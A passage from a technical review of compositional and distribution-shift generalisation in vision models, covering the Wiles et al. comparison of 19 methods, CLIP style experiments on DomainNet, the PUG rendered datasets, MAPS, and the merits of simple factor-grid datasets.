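Rankings of methods agree less when the subject of the images changes too. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, 2021) used one protocol on dSprites, MPI3D, smallNORB and Shapes3D and on two natural datasets, Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from several hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs of animals from automatic cameras in different places). For each dataset, they chose one factor as the label and another, such as the hospital, as the nuisance factor. They compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 networks.

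The training sets differed from the test sets in three ways:

| Difference | Example with shape as the label and colour as the nuisance factor | Best methods over the six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| spurious correlation | most hearts are red and most ellipses blue | learned augmentation |
| low-data drift | very few objects are red | pretraining on ImageNet |
| unseen values | no object is red | pretraining on ImageNet, simple augmentation |

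*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the images. Simple augmentation makes random changes, for example to the colours. Learned augmentation uses an image generator, here CycleGAN, to change only the nuisance factor. It might redraw a red heart in blue. The generated images approximate the exact counterfactuals found in a factor grid, which would explain why learned augmentation works well against correlations in the training data.

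An average over all six datasets mostly reflects the four factor grids, and results on the two natural datasets were different. With unseen values, pretraining was the best method on the factor grids but not on either natural dataset. On Camelyon17, the best methods were augmentation and DANN. DANN trains the representation so that a second network cannot tell which hospital an image comes from. On iWildCam, a vision transformer and an MLP did best, although the MLP was the weakest design in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues.

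Microscope images have little in common with the photographs in ImageNet, which could explain the result on Camelyon17 but not the result on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs. The comparison is also imperfect because Wiles and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for most methods on the factor grids and a ResNet-50 on the natural datasets. For unseen values, they also picked the natural-image networks by their scores on a separate out-of-distribution set, which the factor grids did not have.

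Some results applied to only one factor. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but made networks worse on Camelyon17, where colour may help to identify the tissue. On dSprites, every method predicted colour perfectly for unseen shapes, but not shape for unseen colours. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

The large benefit of pretraining on the factor grids seems to contradict Camposampiero and colleagues, who found that pretraining lowered accuracy on new combinations in Shapes3D and MPI3D. But the tasks were different. Wiles and colleagues asked for one label, so a network did well if it ignored the nuisance factor. Camposampiero and colleagues asked for all the labels at once, so a network that ignored colour would have failed.

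### Unseen pairs of object and style

Natural images can also form a rough grid if a researcher controls only two factors. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) uses object class and picture style. It tests whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

They trained CLIP models from scratch on captioned photographs of all classes and added pictures in up to five other styles from a dataset called DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The test always used the same classes in the same style, so only the training data changed. These are the results when the test images were sketches:

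| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 19.5 |
| the four other styles | 30.1 |
| sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| sketches of some other DomainNet classes, and the four other styles | 28.1 |
| sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| sketches of classes outside DomainNet, and the four other styles | 36.9 |
| sketches that include the test classes, and the four other styles | 44.3 |

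Adding more styles greatly improved accuracy on sketches, even though none of the added pictures was a sketch. Kempf and colleagues kept the size of the training sets similar, so the improvement came from variety, as it did in the factor-grid experiments of Uselis and colleagues. The pattern was the same with larger collections of photographs, up to about 10 million images, and with other types of encoder. Some styles helped more than others, and some slightly lowered accuracy.

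Sketches of other DomainNet classes, surprisingly, did not help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut: if the picture is a sketch, it must show one of the classes it has seen as sketches. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so the shortcut led to errors, much as a network on a factor grid can learn to rule out pairs it has never seen. Sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy from 19.5% to 27.1%, and with the other styles to 36.9%, which is about 70% of the way to the model that had seen sketches of the test classes. (The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so their drawing style may also have played a part.)

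A model trained on all the other styles, and on doodles of some classes, clearly failed to generalise to doodles of the remaining classes. It recognised only 1.7% of them, compared with 50.7% of doodles from the classes it had seen as doodles. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. After they removed the style from all captions, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the classes not seen as doodles was only 0.7%.

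They then compared the model's inner layers. The neurons that mattered most for recognising an object in a doodle overlapped less with those for the same object in other styles. A measure that also accounts for the connections between neurons gave a similarity of 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. This fits the idea that the model processes doodles along a partly separate path that works only for familiar classes, although the difference is modest and does not prove the cause. Montero and colleagues found a related result on Shapes3D, where a representation that looked well organised on the training images still put the pills left out of training in the wrong place.

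### Realistic images with known factors

In DomainNet, everything except class and style varies without control. Other researchers instead make rendered images more realistic while keeping their factors known. For *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. They bought or downloaded 3D models of objects and backgrounds and wrote software that lets a researcher set each factor and receive the image. Producing one image of 512 × 512 pixels takes about a second.

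The first dataset, *PUG: Animals*, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds named the animal correctly in 80% of images with the other 14. Accuracy was much lower with only 30 training backgrounds. Showing some of the animals on every background made the network worse at recognising the remaining animals on the held-out backgrounds. The shortcut from the sketch experiment would explain this, because those backgrounds then predict a small group of animals. By contrast, showing ten animals in every texture helped the network recognise the rest.

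Bordes and colleagues also used the grid to examine nine pretrained models that connect images and text, including several versions of CLIP. They measured whether changing one factor shifts the representations of different animals in the same direction, as it would in an additive representation. On a scale where 1 means the shifts are parallel, their similarity was 0.78 for background but only 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Changing the background alters most of the pixels, so additive structure may be easiest to find where the image changes most.

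The second dataset, *PUG: ImageNet*, is for testing pretrained networks. It shows 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes and changes only one factor at a time, which takes 122 images per object. A complete grid of its 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera angles, 18 object angles and 7 light levels would have about 6.6 billion images. If each of the 64 processors that Bordes and colleagues used took one second per image, rendering the grid would take more than three years, so having realistic images of this many objects meant leaving out combinations of changes.

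The table shows the accuracy of four networks, in percent, on ImageNet photographs and on renderings in which one factor varied:

| Network | Photographs | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| Swin transformer | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
| vision transformer with extra pretraining | 84.3 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 26.6 |
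| CLIP, large version | 72.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Across all the networks in the study, accuracy on photographs was not significantly related to accuracy on the renderings. A rendered object already differs from a photograph before anyone changes its size or lighting, so the low accuracy on the renderings is not due to changes in those factors alone.

### Vision-language models on controlled scenes

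A third dataset, *PUG: SPAR*, tests whether models can match a scene with its description. In the hardest version, the model chooses between two captions that differ only in position or texture, such as "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right" and the same sentence with the animals swapped. Random guessing would score 50%. Bordes and colleagues tested ten models, which scored between 47% and 67%. When the scene had a single animal on the left or right, no model scored above 52.1%.

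The controlled scenes also exposed a weakness in a standard benchmark, ARO. A model can reject some of its wrong captions, such as "the grass eating the horse", without using the image. After Bordes and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 250,000 rendered scenes with captions, its average ARO score rose from 57.3% to 65.4%, which alone would have suggested that the model understood scenes better. Its score on the left-or-right test with one animal rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%.

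Those models date from 2023 or earlier. The 2026 measurements by Uselis and colleagues included newer encoders, such as MetaCLIP 2 and DINOv3. For the encoders that come with a text model, the link between additive representations and accuracy on unseen combinations also held when text prompts replaced trained classifiers. This was true on both PUG: Animals and ImageNet-AO, a set of ImageNet objects with unusual attributes, so the link is not limited to factor grids.

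All these encoders turn an image into a fixed representation in one pass. Current multimodal assistants can reason about an image in many steps, so neither set of results measures how well these assistants would tell left from right.

### MAPS

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, went further in the number of objects. They chose 2,618 realistic 3D models from Sketchfab, a website for such models, covering 560 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A program built on the free software Blender renders them on demand with nine factors:

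- the hue and saturation of the background
- the camera's horizontal angle, elevation, distance and roll
- the horizontal angle, elevation and power of the light

All nine are continuous, so a researcher can request any value within a range.

A network may fail on a rendering because the 3D model is a poor likeness. To check for this, Galella and colleagues used a search program to adjust the nine factors until a pretrained network named the object correctly. A ResNet-50 recognised 99.5% of the objects in at least one scene. Three reference networks all failed on the same five objects, mostly long ones, such as a train, that filled too few pixels. When the camera moved closer, a vision transformer recognised all five.

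The researchers then tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 100 of the classes and 5,000 random scenes for each object. For every image they calculated the margin

*m* = *z*_c − max *z*ᵢ

where *z*_c is the network's score for the correct class and the maximum is over all other classes. The margin is positive when the network is right. A regression then estimated how strongly each factor changed the margin.

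Camera distance had the largest effect, and all the networks did worse as the object moved away. Elevation mattered most at its extremes, when the camera looked at the object from far above or below. These two factors were among the three strongest for every network, whatever its accuracy on ImageNet. Networks with equal accuracy could still be affected differently by other factors, as ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were by background saturation and light power.

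Lighting had little effect in MAPS, but every network scored lowest on it in PUG: ImageNet. The two datasets use different ranges of light, and a factor that varies over a wider range will usually look more important. A dataset's ranking of factors therefore depends partly on the ranges its builders chose.

Galella and colleagues suggest that networks fail at distances and elevations that are rare in ImageNet. They did not measure how often these occur there, and this is where testing pretrained networks gives up the most control:

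| Dataset | Objects | Contains every combination? | Can researchers choose the training combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 4 shapes | yes | yes |
| PUG: Animals | 70 animals | yes | yes |
| PUG: ImageNet | 724 in 151 classes | no, one factor changes at a time | not for the pretrained networks it tests |
| MAPS | 2,618 in 560 classes | no, but the program can render any scene | not for the pretrained networks it tests |

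MAPS also cannot yet vary texture, hide part of an object or put other objects around it, so it leaves out much of the clutter of real photographs. It covers more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but about 13% of its mammal classes and only 5 of the 118 dog breeds.

### The case for simple datasets

The simplicity of the classic grids makes a network's failures easier to explain. Most of the networks that Camposampiero and colleagues trained failed on new pairs of shape and size in dSprites, where the images have no noise, the labels are exact and the shape is in full view. If a network failed on new combinations in photographs, the researchers would have to rule out wrong labels, hidden objects and many other causes before blaming the combinations.

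One clear failure is enough to refute a general claim. Montero and colleagues' decoder failed to generalise even though it received the ground-truth factors as separate coordinates. Separate coordinates therefore do not guarantee generalisation, and results on more realistic images could not change that conclusion.

A failure on a dataset with few values per factor may make a task look harder than it is for a network with broader training. Shapes3D has only four shapes, so a network can fit the training images without learning shape in a general way. Uselis and colleagues got better results with more values per factor and with pretrained encoders.

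Success on a simple grid is weaker evidence, because a network may succeed in a way that works only on that grid. High scores on Shapes3D did not carry over even to MPI3D, which also shows one object in a controlled scene. A researcher who chose a training method by its results on those two datasets would include random colour changes, which would hurt performance on the tissue images of Camelyon17.

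Some successful designs also need labels that natural images do not come with. The separate networks and Attribute Invariant Networks of Camposampiero and colleagues require a label for each factor they separate. The researchers leave tests on large photograph collections such as COCO and ImageNet to future work, since the factors there are noisy and may be unknown. Their similarity index would also be hard to apply to such collections, because it counts shared values and so requires a list of factors.
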